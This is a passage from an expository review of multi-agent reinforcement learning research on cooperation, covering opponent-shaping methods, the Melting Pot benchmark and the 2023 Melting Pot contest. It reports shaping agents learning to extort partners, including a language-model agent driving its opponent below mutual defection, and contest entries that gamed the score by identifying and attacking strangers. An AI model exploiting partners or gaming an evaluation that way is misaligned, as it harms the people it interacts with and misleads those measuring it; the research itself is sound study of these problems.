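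LOLA also benefits the agent that uses it. A LOLA agent scored −1.28 against an independent learner, which scored −1.54, and two LOLA agents playing each other scored −1.04 each. An agent that extended LOLA by assuming its opponent also used it scored lower against a LOLA agent than a second LOLA agent did.

In the Coin Game, independent learners picked up coins regardless of color. When LOLA agents could read the parameters of each other's neural networks, about 80% of the coins they picked up were their own color. When they had to infer the parameters from behavior, about 60% were, not far above the 50% expected of a player who ignores color.

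LOLA also contradicts itself when two LOLA agents meet, because each assumes that the other is an ordinary learner. *COLA* (2022) calls the resulting behavior "arrogant", since each agent expects to shape the other without adapting to being shaped. *LOQA* (2024) reviews several attempts to repair LOLA, including COLA, which makes the agents' assumptions about each other consistent, and SOS, which blends LOLA with a more stable rule. LOQA itself influences the opponent through the opponent's estimates of its own returns, without using imagined parameter updates.

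### Shaping over many episodes

*Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (Khan, Willi and colleagues, 2023) extends the horizon beyond a single learning step by treating the partner's whole learning process as the environment. Its agent, Shaper, plays a series of episodes, called a trial, against an ordinary learner that updates its policy after each episode. Shaper's parameters stay fixed during the trial, but its memory carries over between episodes. After the trial, the training procedure adjusts Shaper's parameters to increase its total reward over all the episodes. The method needs neither the partner's parameters nor the second derivatives in LOLA's update.

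Shaper uses memory within an episode to retaliate and memory across episodes to track how its partner is learning. In one test on the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the partner stopped learning after two episodes. Shaper switched to exploiting the partner's fixed policy and averaged −0.8 per round. A version without memory across episodes did not adapt and averaged −1.25.

The larger test was IPD in the Matrix, a game from Melting Pot. Players with a limited view wander around a grid and collect two kinds of coins, "cooperate" and "defect". When one player hits the other with a beam, both receive the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma, with the coins they hold as their strategies. A player holding one cooperate coin and three defect coins counts as cooperating with probability 25%. These are the average rewards per episode against an ordinary learner:

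| Agent | Its own reward | The learner's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Shaper | 22.4 | 21.5 |
| M-FOS, an earlier shaping method | 15.5 | 23.9 |
| Good Shepherd, a shaper without memory | 16.2 | 24.4 |
| A second ordinary learner | 5.6 | 5.6 |

All three shapers left both players much better off than two ordinary learners playing each other. Shaper produced the highest total, though its partner earned slightly less than the other two shapers' partners.

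Shaper achieved this partly by controlling which coins were left for the learner. Early in a trial it picked up almost all the coins, especially the defect ones, so the learner found mostly cooperate coins and got its first rewards for cooperating. This method works on a grid but has no equivalent in a payoff table, where neither player can remove the other's option to defect.

Khan and colleagues used evolution strategies, a computationally demanding training method that makes random changes to a network and favors those that score well over whole trials. When they trained M-FOS with PPO instead, its reward fell from 15.5 to 7.4.

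### The trouble with the Coin Game

Khan and colleagues also ran their agents in the Coin Game and concluded that it is unsuitable for studying behavior that extends over many steps, because Good Shepherd, which has no memory, did about as well as Shaper. Against a learner, Good Shepherd earned 5.4 and Shaper earned 4.6. An agent without memory should be unable to punish a partner for earlier actions.

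An agent without memory could respond to the other agent's past behavior here because the current state often reveals it. In this version of the game, a new coin appears as soon as someone takes one. If both agents and a coin are on the same square, the agents almost certainly just went for the same coin and the new one appeared where they were standing, so one of them was after the other's color. Lerer and Peysakhovich had claimed that cooperation in this game is impossible without memory. Both claims may be right for their own versions, since coins in the 2017 game appeared periodically.

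The second problem is that a competent agent can win without shaping anyone. It reaches every coin first, so the beginner never receives a reward and has nothing to learn from. The resulting scores resemble those from successful exploitation. Lerer and Peysakhovich had noticed the same thing when they paired new learners with trained defectors. Khan and colleagues recommend first checking that a beginner can learn at all against a trained ordinary agent. They also found that showing agents the board from their own position helped.

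Other work suggests that the Coin Game is close to the original payoff matrix. Badjatiya, Sarkar and colleagues (2020), in *Inducing Cooperative behaviour in Sequential-Social dilemmas through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, had untrained agents play a three-by-three Coin Game and recorded the last three states before each reward. They trained a network on these sequences and sorted its internal representations into two clusters, one for sequences in which an agent took a coin of its own color and one for the rest. They then trained one policy on each cluster and let agents choose between the two at every step, which turned the game back into a repeated matrix game. This method would be much harder to apply to Clean Up, where a player who cleans now may be about to free-ride for the next hundred steps.

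The LOLA result still holds despite this criticism, because agents that take 80% of their coins in their own color are cooperating. But the Coin Game can't show that LOLA would work in a game where defection takes many steps and leaves no visible trace. Researchers still rely on the Coin Game, including in the 2026 comparison of payment schemes.

### From extortion to cooperation

An agent that can steer a learner can steer it towards an unfair outcome. If A fixes x at 0.4 in the example with A and B, B still gains by cooperating, because 3 × 0.4 − 1 is positive, so B learns to cooperate in every round. A then gets 3.6 and B gets 1.2. Mutual defection would give each of them 1, so A gains 2.6 and B gains 0.2. Press and Dyson described such strategies in 2012 and called them extortion.

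Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, found that shapers trained against ordinary learners learn to extort them, even when the shapers start out as pure defectors. When two such extortionists then trained against each other, they became cooperative. The example suggests that this happens because each extortionist rewards the other for cooperating more. If A and B both return 40% of favors, cooperation soon dies out and each gets 1, but either player would get 1.2 by always cooperating while the other still returned 40%.

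Shapers trained only with other shapers stayed at mutual defection. None of them updated its policy during a trial, so none could learn that its behavior affects what others learn. In a mixed group, shapers came to cooperate with each other, because the ordinary learners gave them an incentive to stop defecting and the other shapers gave them an incentive to move beyond extortion.

Meulemans and colleagues use this to explain why LOLA worked. A LOLA agent simulates an ordinary learner that starts from the other LOLA agent's current policy. After one simulated step, this learner still behaves much like a LOLA agent, so there is pressure both to extort it and to go beyond extortion. After 20 steps, it has become an ordinary learner that can be extorted, and only the pressure to extort remains. Two LOLA agents that looked 20 steps ahead cooperated less and did badly because each tried to extort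 the other.

COALA-PG corrects how a shaper assigns credit to its actions. Learners usually update from many games at once. Suppose a partner learns from 100 parallel games, and by cooperating in one of them the shaper loses 1 point but makes each of the next 100 games worth 0.03 points more. The total gain is 3 points, but a method that follows each game separately compares a loss of 1 with a gain of 0.03 and learns to defect. COALA-PG counts later rewards across the whole batch. With the same neural network, M-FOS and a version of COALA-PG that ignored the batch both ended in defection in the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

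Meulemans and colleagues then tested COALA-PG in CleanUp-lite, the two-player version of Clean Up. In a mixed group, COALA-PG agents earned more with each other than agents trained by the other methods did. They shared the cleaning more evenly and froze each other with the beam less often. Against ordinary learners, they left most of the cleaning to the partner. The learner still did better than it did with the other trained agents, because less fighting and cleaner water meant more apples. The experiment used five training runs, and the ordinary learners needed special treatment because they would have learned too slowly from scratch. Such slow learning limits shaping in bigger games, since a shaper can only learn to influence a partner whose behavior changes while the two interact.

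Shaping can exploit a partner more than extortion does. In Khan and colleagues' repeated prisoner's dilemma, which has the same payoffs as Foerster's, Shaper got −0.1 per round and its partner got −2.8. A player who always defects in that game gets at least −2 per round, so the partner had learned a worse strategy than that. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) reports a similar result for a language model, whose opponent earned less than it would have from mutual defection.

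The learner did much better in IPD in the Matrix, earning nearly as much as Shaper. Khan and colleagues point out that players in this game cannot interact until both hold a coin, so a shaper benefits from helping its partner learn to collect them. How exploitative shaping becomes thus depends on whether the shaper needs a capable partner, and the rules of a spatial game can create that need.

### Advantage Alignment and the commons

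Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, reduced opponent shaping to a small change in ordinary learning. The advantage of an action is how much better it is for an agent than what the agent would expect on average in that situation. Policy-gradient methods such as PPO make actions with a positive advantage more likely. Advantage Alignment replaces agent 1's advantage at step t with

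A₁(t) + βγ × (discounted sum of agent 1's past advantages) × A₂(t)

where A₂ is the other agent's advantage and β sets the strength of the effect. Suppose that an action costs agent 1 an advantage of 1 and gives agent 2 an advantage of 3, and that βγ is 0.5. If agent 1's past advantages sum to 2, the modified advantage is −1 + 0.5 × 2 × 3 = 2, and the action becomes more likely. If they sum to −2, it is −4, and the action becomes less likely. The agent learns to help a partner when things have been going well and to harm it when they have not. Duque and colleagues show that LOLA, under certain conditions, and LOQA contain a term of the same form.

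Advantage Alignment closely resembles adding social preferences to rewards, since an agent whose past interactions went well learns as if it had a stake in its partner's success. Unlike a fixed preference, this stake shrinks, and can turn negative, when the interactions go badly. In a bargaining game, PPO agents trained on the sum of both rewards did well with each other but kept cooperating with selfish agents that exploited them. Advantage Alignment agents cooperated with each other and avoided being exploited by an agent that always defected. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) uses the method to train language models because it is expected to produce both cooperation and resistance to exploitation.

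Duque and colleagues prove that the method's added term vanishes at any Nash equilibrium, which they present as a guarantee of stability. But mutual defection is also a Nash equilibrium, so the method leaves it in place and does nothing to move agents that have already settled there.

The most ambitious test was Melting Pot's seven-player Commons Harvest, in which five copies of the trained agent shared the apples with two greedy agents they had not trained with. On a scale where a random agent scores 0 and a strong selfish agent scores 1, the Advantage Alignment agents averaged 1.63, and the best other method reached 0.94. In the games that Duque and colleagues illustrate, the Advantage Alignment agents kept more apple patches alive for longer than PPO agents did, including PPO agents trained on the group's total reward.

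That is the largest spatial game in which any opponent-shaping method described here has clearly succeeded, but the figure is for the best of ten training runs, so we can infer little from it about a typical run. It is also unclear how much reciprocity was involved. The two greedy agents were not learning during the test, so the others could not shape them. The other five held back even though greedy agents were present throughout, so their restraint may not depend on how others behave. One could test this by adding or removing greedy agents and checking whether the others changed how much they picked.

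The formula for larger groups raises a further doubt. As written in *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping*, it multiplies an agent's own past advantages by the current advantage of each other player and adds up the results. The past advantages are the same for every player, so the formula doesn't distinguish the player who cleaned the river from the one who ate the apples. This doesn't matter with two players, because each agent has only one other player to respond to, but with seven the update rewards or punishes all the others together.

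### Cooperation without a special learning rule

The newest work in this line drops much of the earlier methods' complexity. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained neural networks that take the history of the episode so far as input, so they can adapt to a partner within a game without changing their parameters. Each agent played half its training games against another learning agent and half against randomly drawn fixed strategies, each defined by five cooperation probabilities like those in the LOLA experiments. The agents were not told which kind of partner they had.

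The learning agents came to cooperate with each other in a 100-round prisoner's dilemma under two training methods, one of which was advantage actor-critic, a standard algorithm for independent learners. They defected when the researchers removed the fixed strategies, and also when the agents were told at the start of each game whom they were facing.

To explain this, Weis and colleagues studied the steps of the process separately. Agents trained only against the fixed strategies learned to infer a partner's strategy during the game and respond to it. A new agent trained against one of these adaptive agents learned to extort it. Two extortionists trained against each other then moved towards cooperation. Meulemans and colleagues had found the same sequence, but here the partner adapts within a single game, and the same agent can both shape and be shaped. Agents given their partner's identity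 don't need to infer it, so they never develop the adaptability that makes them open to influence.

Du and colleagues had already argued that agents must meet sufficiently varied behavior in training to reciprocate with willing strangers and resist exploitation by others. In the experiments by Weis and colleagues, agents trained without this variety did not cooperate even with each other. But they tested only the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where varying five probabilities produces a wide range of partners. Partners with random policies in Clean Up would mostly wander about, and an agent would learn little about reciprocity from them.

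### What carried over from the repeated game

Most of these methods proved themselves on the repeated prisoner's dilemma before their inventors tried anything larger. The table gives the largest spatial test of each and what it required:

| Method | Largest spatial test | Players | What it required |
|---|---|---|---|
| amTFT | Coin Game, altered Pong | 2 | A simulator and the partner's rewards |
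| LOLA | Coin Game | 2 | The partner's parameters, or an estimate of them |
| Shaper | IPD in the Matrix | 2 | Evolution strategies over whole trials of a partner's learning |
| COALA-PG | CleanUp-lite | 2 | Ordinary learners in the group |
| Advantage Alignment | Commons Harvest | 7 | Estimates of the other players' advantages during training |
| In-context inference | None | 2 | Varied fixed strategies to train against |

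The central idea carried over to grid games, where agents with unchanged rewards reached better outcomes when their training accounted for how partners respond. However, there is little evidence that it works in groups, and two features of the larger games make reciprocity harder than in the matrix game.

In games with more than two players, retaliation is hard to direct at one player. An agent that stops cooperating in a two-player game hurts only its partner, but if one of seven harvesters overeats and another responds by overeating too, the other five also lose apples. A beam that hits a single player avoids this, but then the agents need to learn to punish as well as to cooperate, and in Clean Up the beam's penalty does little to make anyone clean.

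Retaliation may also do permanent damage. Tit-for-tat works in the repeated prisoner's dilemma because the payoff table is the same in every round, so two players who have been retaliating can resume cooperation and get 3 points each. In Commons Harvest, a patch that has been picked bare stays bare until the next episode. If an agent answers overharvesting with overharvesting, there may be nothing left to harvest by the time it is ready to cooperate again.

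## How Melting Pot tests agents with unfamiliar partners

Most of the experiments so far scored agents on the rewards they earned with their training partners. These scores can mislead, because an agent may rely on habits that only those partners have. In a seven-agent game of Clean Up, for example, one agent may settle into cleaning the river while the other six eat apples. The group's score is high, and the six have no reason to learn to clean. If a stranger who never cleans replaces the cleaner, the apples stop growing, and the training scores would not have shown this risk.

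Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, found that independent learners overfit to each other's policies. They proposed joint-policy correlation as a measure of this overfitting and reported that it got worse when agents could see less of their surroundings. *Territory Paint Wars* (2026) gives another example, with two PPO agents trained against each other in a competitive game. After 8,000 episodes, one agent won 73.5% of its games against an opponent that moved at random, but by episode 12,000 it won only 21.6%. The two agents' win rates against each other stayed near 50% throughout because each kept adapting to the other.

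Overfitting of this kind is common but not inevitable, so researchers have to test for it. In *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026), simulated drivers did about as well with partners from separate training runs as with their own. *IPPO Learns the Game, Not the Team* (2025) reports that, in one game, independent PPO learners did as well with new teammates as agents that had trained with a changing set of partners.

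### The protocol

*Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) introduced a suite of such tests. Designing a new game for every test takes a lot of work, but changing the partners in a multiplayer game is enough to make a new test. The suite therefore separates the physical environment from the players in it. The substrate consists of the map, the objects and the rules. The agents under test are the focal population, and the background population consists of pre-trained agents, or bots, that the focal population has never met. A substrate and a background population together make a scenario.

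Researchers can train agents on the substrate for as long as they like and by any method. They may show an agent the other players' rewards during training, but not during the test. The agents never train with the bots. The agents' parameters stay fixed during a test, so they can adapt to an unfamiliar player only by using their memory of the current episode.

The main score is the focal per-capita return, the mean return of the tested agents:

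focal per-capita return = (1/m) × Σ cᵢ × E[Rᵢ]

The sum runs over all players. Here m is the number of focal players, cᵢ is 1 for a focal player and 0 for a bot, and E[Rᵢ] is player i's expected return, averaged over chance events and over which agents and bots take part. If four focal players collect 30, 30, 10 and 10 apples, the score is 20, however many apples the bots collect. Leibo and colleagues suggest tracking the bots' returns as a secondary measure, since harm to the bots may indicate how the agents would affect people.

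The test fills each focal slot by drawing an agent at random from the trained population, independently of the other slots, so the same agent can fill several slots while another is left out. This is meant to penalize groups with a fixed division of labor. If only one of seven trained agents has learned to clean, the chance that it fills none of four focal slots is (6/7)⁴, or about 54%.

Scenarios differ in who is in the majority:

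- In resident mode, focal players outnumber the bots. These scenarios usually test whether a group's way of cooperating survives a few strangers.
- In visitor mode, the bots outnumber the focal players, who often have to recognise a local convention and follow it. For example, berries in Allelopathic Harvest ripen faster when more of the map has the same color. In one scenario, four focal players who prefer red berries join twelve bots who plant green ones. The visitors do best to plant green too.
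- In universalization mode, there are no bots. The test draws one trained agent and fills every slot with a copy of it, which answers the question "what if everyone behaved like that?"

Some scenarios split the players evenly between the agents being tested and unfamiliar partners. The universalization test, in which every player is a copy of the same agent, is a good way to find hidden specialists, although it doesn't involve unfamiliar partners and researchers could easily include it in training. In Chemistry: Metabolic Cycles, players have to keep two food-producing reactions going. One group of agents averaged 237.9 in training, while copies of a single agent averaged 1.5.

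### Building the strangers

The bots are themselves products of reinforcement learning, which saves the designers from programming each one by hand. Leibo and colleagues describe three stages.

To make a bot, designers decide how it should behave and write a reward function that rewards that behavior. Substrates record events such as eating an apple or hitting another player, so designers who want an aggressive bot can reward hits. Training a bot this way is easier than training a focal agent, which has to learn from the image on its screen and the game's own rewards. When one reward cannot produce the behavior, designers train a network to pursue several simple goals and write a short script that switches between them. This is how they made a Clean Up bot that cleans only when others are cleaning.

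For Commons Harvest: Partnership, the designers needed bots that could do something no existing agent could. Each room of apples in the game has two entrances, so two players must guard it together and trust each other not to overharvest. The designers drew an invisible line down the middle of each room and penalised the bots for crossing it. Each bot learned to stay on its side, guard its own entrance and harvest its own half with restraint, which made it a good partner even though it had no concept of partnership.

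A bot must behave as intended with focal agents it has never met, so in the second stage the designers train it alongside agents that are likely to resemble them. For a rock-paper-scissors game, they trained bots that each specialized in one move together with agents that learned from the game's ordinary reward.

Finally, the designers run 10 to 30 episodes in which the candidate plays with other bots, some familiar and some not, and reject it if it does not behave as trained. But the bots can also overfit to their training partners, and the designers cannot check them against agents that other researchers have yet to train. For example, a bot labelled as a reciprocator might fail to recognise that an unusual focal agent is cooperating.

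### One Clean Up test from start to finish

One of the seven Clean Up scenarios from 2021 puts four focal agents with three free-riders. It tests whether a group can keep the river clean when almost half the players never help.

In this example, the researchers first trained seven agents together on the Clean Up substrate for a billion steps each. At 1,000 steps per episode, that is a million episodes, compared with 40,000 in the first Gathering experiments. The agents shared their rewards and used V-MPO, then among the best learning algorithms for single-player games. By the end of training, they averaged 188.6 apples each.

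The researchers then fixed the agents' parameters, drew four of the seven as focal players, and added three bots that eat apples but never clean. The focal players averaged 28.4 apples.

Free-riding explains only part of this drop. The test also breaks up the trained team, so the draw may leave out the agents that did most of the cleaning. In the universalization test, where there are no free-riders, seven copies of one agent averaged 13.5 apples. This suggests the team had relied on specialists.

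The last step puts the result on a common scale. For each scenario, Leibo and colleagues give the worst agent a score of 0 and the best a score of 1, with the others in between:

score = (return − lowest return) / (highest return − lowest return)

The ends of the scale are usually set by an agent that acts at random and an exploiter, which trains directly on the test scenario for its own reward. Here the exploiter earned nothing, as did all the selfish agents, so practising on the test did not help a selfish learner. The reward-sharing V-MPO agents had the highest return and therefore scored 1, even though they earned only about a seventh of what they had earned in training.

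### The results of 2021

The first release had 21 substrates and about 85 scenarios, with two to sixteen players. The games included social dilemmas, purely competitive games and games of pure common interest. Leibo and colleagues tested three algorithms: A3C, V-MPO and OPRE, which had been designed for games with several players. Except in the purely competitive games, they also trained a "prosocial" variant of each algorithm, in which every agent received the group's average reward.

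V-MPO did best on average, followed by OPRE and A3C, but its lead came mainly from competitive games. In games with mixed motives, the three did about equally well. Leibo and colleagues trained each algorithm only once per substrate, so their results do not measure variation between training runs.

Reward-sharing agents did worse overall than selfish ones, but Clean Up was an exception. These are the mean returns there:

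| Clean Up | A3C, selfish | A3C, sharing | OPRE, selfish | OPRE, sharing | V-MPO, selfish | V-MPO, sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven agents trained together | 0.0 | 36.9 | 0.0 | 72.8 | 0.0 | 188.6 |
| Four with three free-riders | 0.0 | 3.5 | 0.0 | 18.7 | 0.0 | 28.4 |
| Three with four bots that clean and rarely eat | 91.5 | 380.3 | 330.6 | 290.7 | 280.5 | 354.5 |

Only the reward-sharing agents learned to do better than chance with their training partners, but the selfish agents collected plenty of apples when they visited bots that did the cleaning for them.

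In Commons Harvest: Open, where sixteen players share a map without rooms, sharing rewards helped only as long as there were few strangers:

| Commons Harvest: Open | A3C, selfish | A3C, sharing | V-MPO, selfish | V-MPO, sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sixteen agents trained together | 16.1 | 51.2 | 16.3 | 65.7 |
| Fourteen with two greedy bots | 16.1 | 16.4 | 16.2 | 24.5 |
| Ten with six greedy bots | 16.7 | 5.5 | 15.9 | 13.4 |

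Agents that moved at random averaged 30.0 apples with one another, almost twice as many as selfish agents after a billion steps of training. The reward-sharing agents did far better than either group when they played with their training partners. But a greedy player can take the apples that others leave to regrow, and the greedy bots also fire at other players. With six of these bots on the map, the reward-sharing agents earned less than the selfish ones. They had not met a greedy player late in training, so they had no reason to learn how to keep one away from the apples.

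Leibo and colleagues argue that reward-sharing agents did poorly in several games because they learned only to cooperate, which left them open to exploitation by defectors. This explanation fits Commons Harvest, but not all the games they apply it to. In Stag Hunt in the Matrix, reward-sharing OPRE agents averaged 41.6 when they played with each other, and selfish ones averaged 29.5 when they did the same. When a single agent joined seven bots that hunt stag, the reward-sharing agents averaged 16.4 and the selfish ones 34.1. The bots were cooperating, so exploitation cannot explain the gap.

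The problem may instead lie in how the agents trained. An agent that receives the group's average reward earns points when two other players hunt together, so it has less reason to look for partners itself. Researchers call this the "lazy agent" problem, and Leibo and colleagues mention it as one difficulty with training on a shared reward. A lone visitor's score counts only its own hunts, so any such laziness would show up there.

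The bots usually did better alongside reward-sharing agents than alongside selfish ones. There were exceptions in the cooking and chemistry games, where the reward-sharing agents had not learned the tasks well enough to be useful partners.

### Version 2.0

*Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) enlarged the suite to more than 50 substrates and 250 scenarios and added support for players with different roles. A role determines what a player can see and do, so researchers can test games in which players are not interchangeable. In Bach or Stravinsky in the Matrix, for instance, half the players prefer one meeting point and half prefer the other. Agents train for particular roles, and the test fills each role by drawing from the agents trained for it.

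The new version has nine Clean Up scenarios instead of seven, and some of the old ones have changed. In 2021, one scenario had a bot that cleaned if at least one other player did. In the new version, it waits for two. Results from the two versions are therefore not comparable, even for scenarios with the same name. One of the new scenarios also seems impossible as described. Two focal players are supposed to get five bots to start cleaning, but the bots wait until at least three other players are cleaning.

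Agapiou and colleagues trained each algorithm three times per substrate, again for a billion steps per agent. This time the order was almost reversed, with A3C, now called ACB, in first place, followed by V-MPO and OPRE. They attribute this mainly to a component that rescales returns so that the same settings work in games with large and small rewards. V-MPO already had it in 2021, and the other two got it for the new version. If that is right, the first ranking partly reflected which algorithms had this component. They also warn against treating the algorithms' results as definitive, since they did not tune the agents carefully.

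As before, reward-sharing agents did worse overall but were the only ones to clearly beat chance in Clean Up. They also outscored the other agents in Commons Harvest: Open and in the Matrix versions of the prisoner's dilemma and Stag Hunt. In Collaborative Cooking, a game of preparing soup together, agents scored close to chance. When the partner was a skilled bot, an agent that moved at random did better than any trained agent because it stayed out of the bot's way.

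The common scale gave misleading scores in Coins. None of the algorithms learned to cooperate there, but all of them scored high because random play produces a large loss. If random agents average −100 and the best agent gets 5, for example, trained agents that get 0 score 100/105, or about 0.95.

The description of Google DeepMind's released *Melting Pot* package no longer lists universalization among the things the suite tests. Researchers still use the substrates. *One Policy, Infinite NPCs* (2026), for example, includes Clean Up and two others. Tests of language models have also adopted the separation of game and background population, as in *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (2025).

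### Payoff tables on a map

A large family of Melting Pot games builds a payoff table into a spatial world. One of them is Prisoner's Dilemma in the Matrix, and a two-player version of it was the larger test for Shaper. Players collect color-coded items for cooperating and defecting, and the items a player holds set its mixed strategy, the probability of each move. When one player hits another with a beam, both receive the expected payoffs from their strategies.

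The 2021 version uses the payoffs R = 3, S = 0, T = 4 and P = 1. Suppose you hold three cooperate items and one defect item, and the other player holds one and three. You cooperate with probability 0.75 and the other player with probability 0.25. The four possible outcomes contribute to your payoff as follows:

| Outcome | Probability | Your payoff | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875 | 3 | 0.5625 |
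| Only you cooperate | 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.5625 | 0 | 0 |
| Only the other cooperates | 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.0625 | 4 | 0.25 |
| Both defect | 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875 | 1 | 0.1875 |

You receive 1.0. The other player receives 3.0, which is the same 0.5625 and 0.1875 from when you both make the same choice, plus 0.5625 × 4 = 2.25 from when only you cooperate. The game awards these averages directly rather than drawing an outcome at random.

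In the 2021 version, the player with the lower payoff then loses its items and leaves the game for 200 steps, while the winner keeps its items and can immediately look for another opponent. In a tie, the player that fired stays. With these payoffs, the player with the larger share of defect items always wins, so defecting has an advantage beyond the payoffs in the table.

This advantage may have been larger than the one in the table. Here are the mean returns of the A3C agents, with the eight slots filled in different ways:

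| Prisoner's Dilemma in the Matrix, 2021 | Selfish | Sharing |
|---|---|---|
| Eight agents trained together | 7.1 | 20.0 |
| Six with two defectors | 7.4 | 6.3 |
| One with seven cooperators | 30.9 | 5.7 |
| One with seven bots that retaliate after two defections | 52.3 | 8.7 |

In the table, defecting against a cooperator yields 4, a third more than the 3 for cooperating. But selfish visitors among cooperators earned more than five times as much as reward-sharing ones. No encounter yields more than 4, so the selfish visitors must have averaged nearly eight encounters per episode. The reward-sharing visitors' return of 5.7 is what a fully cooperative player would get from about two. Much of the gap therefore came from the number of encounters. Winners staying on the map would explain this, though the reward-sharing agents may also have sought fewer encounters.

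The bots in the last row cooperate until others have defected against them twice, then defect against everyone for the rest of the episode. Leibo and colleagues expected a visitor to do best by cooperating until near the end. Yet the selfish agents earned six times as much as the reward-sharing agents, despite much lower returns in training. They may have defected twice against each of the seven bots in turn, which would bring 7 × 2 × 4 = 56, close to the 52.3 they earned.

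Version 2.0 removed the winner's advantage. After an encounter, both players leave for a while, and both start again with one item of each color. Because of these starting items, players can no longer commit fully to one move. A player that collects seven cooperate items, for example, holds eight out of nine and cooperates with probability 0.89. The temptation payoff rose from 4 to 5, which increased greed from 1 to 2. Reward-sharing agents nevertheless did best in the new version, which is consistent with the idea that the old removal rule had put them at a disadvantage. But the scenarios and agents also changed, so the rule may not explain the result. Version 2.0 has an eight-player "Arena" form and a two-player "Repeated" form, in which trained agents usually meet more than 50 times per episode.

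These games remove several of the payoff table's limits. Choosing a strategy takes time because a player has to find the items, and players can cooperate to varying degrees. A player can watch what others collect and respond before an encounter, but it sees only part of the map and can't see other players' inventories. With eight players on the map, it can also choose its partners. In the scenario with two defectors, for example, the six focal agents would do best to avoid them and cooperate with each other.

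Each encounter is still limited to two players, who cannot talk, make agreements or change the payoffs. The designers also decided in advance what counts as cooperation by giving it its own color. In Clean Up or Commons Harvest, researchers have to judge whether an agent is cooperating from its behavior over many steps.

Giving each move a color also removes much of the original reason for using spatial games, which was that cooperating may be harder or easier to learn than defecting. Unlike in Wolfpack, both moves here require walking to an item and picking it up. One move is harder than the other only when its items run short, as cooperate items often do when many players want them. An agent may still find it hard to learn when to cooperate, but if it always defects, researchers can at least rule out that it couldn't carry out the cooperative move.

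## Whether high benchmark scores mean cooperation

When Leibo and colleagues released Melting Pot in 2021, they wrote that its problems "seem to require agents that understand trust, generosity, and forgiveness". Two years later, a team won a public contest on four of its games with hand-written rules and a path-search routine. The rules included ways to tell teammates from strangers and, in one game, to hunt the strangers down.

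### The 2023 contest

The contest drew more than 600 participants in over 100 teams, according to its organisers, Trivedi, Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Melting Pot Contest*. AIcrowd, the platform that hosted it, told entrants that success required "true cooperative intelligence". They had to submit agents for four games:

| Game | Players | Source of conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma in the Matrix: Arena | 8 | Defecting pays more in each encounter |
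| Clean Up | 7 | While some players clean, others eat the apples |
| Allelopathic Harvest | 16 | Berries ripen fastest if everyone plants one color, but players prefer different colors |
| Territory: Rooms | 9 | Players earn points from walls they have claimed, and can break into other rooms and shoot the players there |

Teams first practised on 22 scenarios whose bots they could inspect. The organisers held back another 51. For ten days, teams could submit agents, see how they scored on 12 of these, and revise them. Each of the 23 remaining teams then picked up to three submissions, and the organisers ran them for 80 episodes in all 51 scenarios. Eight of the 23 teams scored above 1, the score that matched the best result Agapiou and colleagues had published for Melting Pot 2.0.

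The winning team, Marlshmallows, trained no agents. It wrote separate rules for each game, watched how they performed and adjusted them. In Clean Up, the rules work like this:

1. All the team's agents walk to the west wall and line up.
2. At step 35, the two agents nearest the water become cleaners, and the others in the line eat apples for the rest of the episode. Any agent that has not reached the wall by then also becomes a cleaner.
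3. A cleaner leaves to eat apples if it has seen no dirt for 20 steps, or if it has recently seen enough other players in the water. For one of the two original cleaners "enough" means two, and for the other it means three.
4. The cleaner goes back to work when it has seen no apples for 3 steps.

This is a sensible way to deal with free-riders, because the cleaners do the work if nobody else will and stop when strangers are doing enough of it. Self-interested learners playing with each other had earned nothing in this game after a billion steps of training. But the winning agents didn't have to learn whether cleaning was in their own interest, because their team decided that for them. The team could assign the roles because it controlled every tested agent.

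In the prisoner's dilemma, the same team's agents went for the defect items and collected cooperate items only when they could see no others. This did not work well even for the agents. Trivedi and colleagues estimated the abilities of eight entries in each game, and the overall winner had the lowest estimated ability in this one. The two top teams ranked highly because they did very well in a few games, but they did badly in the rest.

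### How the score rewarded hostility to strangers

The organisers defined cooperative intelligence as an agent's ability to "achieve its goals in ways that also promote social welfare", where social welfare meant the total return of all players, including bots. But the ranking used only the mean return of the tested agents. The organisers had chosen scenarios in which an agent could do well for both itself and the group, but the score did not require it to do both.

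Trivedi and colleagues later found that teams with high scores often left the bots with poor returns. The problem was worst among entries that used hand-written rules. In one episode of Territory: Rooms, two tested agents killed the only stranger and then divided the territory between themselves.

Suppose, for example, that each of three players holds walls that will bring 30 points over the episode. The two tested agents score 30 each, and all three players together earn 90. If the two kill the stranger at the start and take over its walls, but destroy 6 points' worth in the fight, they get 42 each. Their score rises by 40%, although the total drops to 84 and the stranger gets nothing.

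The winning team's agents had to know who their teammates were. They began Territory: Rooms with a fixed routine of turning and firing the beam that claims walls, so a neighbor that did not do the same had to be a stranger. When two players met later, each was supposed to fire the beam once as a greeting. There are only eight other players to greet, so an agent that fired more than eight times could be identified as a bot.

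Other teams had similar ideas. In Clean Up, team monkey_king's agents met beside the river and stood in a line so they could tell how many teammates they had and who should clean. In one scenario, the bots started cleaning if a tested agent did so first. The monkey_king agents lined up, got the bots to clean and then ate apples for the rest of the episode. Two other teams wrote that the best plan for the prisoner's dilemma was to cooperate with teammates and defect against strangers. One of them, MeltingTeam, could not find a way to distinguish teammates from strangers using the screen image, so it trained its agents to cooperate with everyone.

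The organisers had not expected this because they had assumed that learning agents would not exploit the difference between tested agents and bots, and had not considered rules written by hand. The assumption was reasonable for an agent that trains only with its own population, since it never meets strangers and has no reason to learn to treat them worse. But a person writing rules knows that the agent will meet strangers and that the strangers' returns do not count.

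Trivedi and colleagues drew three lessons:

- Hand-written rules fitted themselves to the score more closely than learned policies did, and teams that used them found loopholes.
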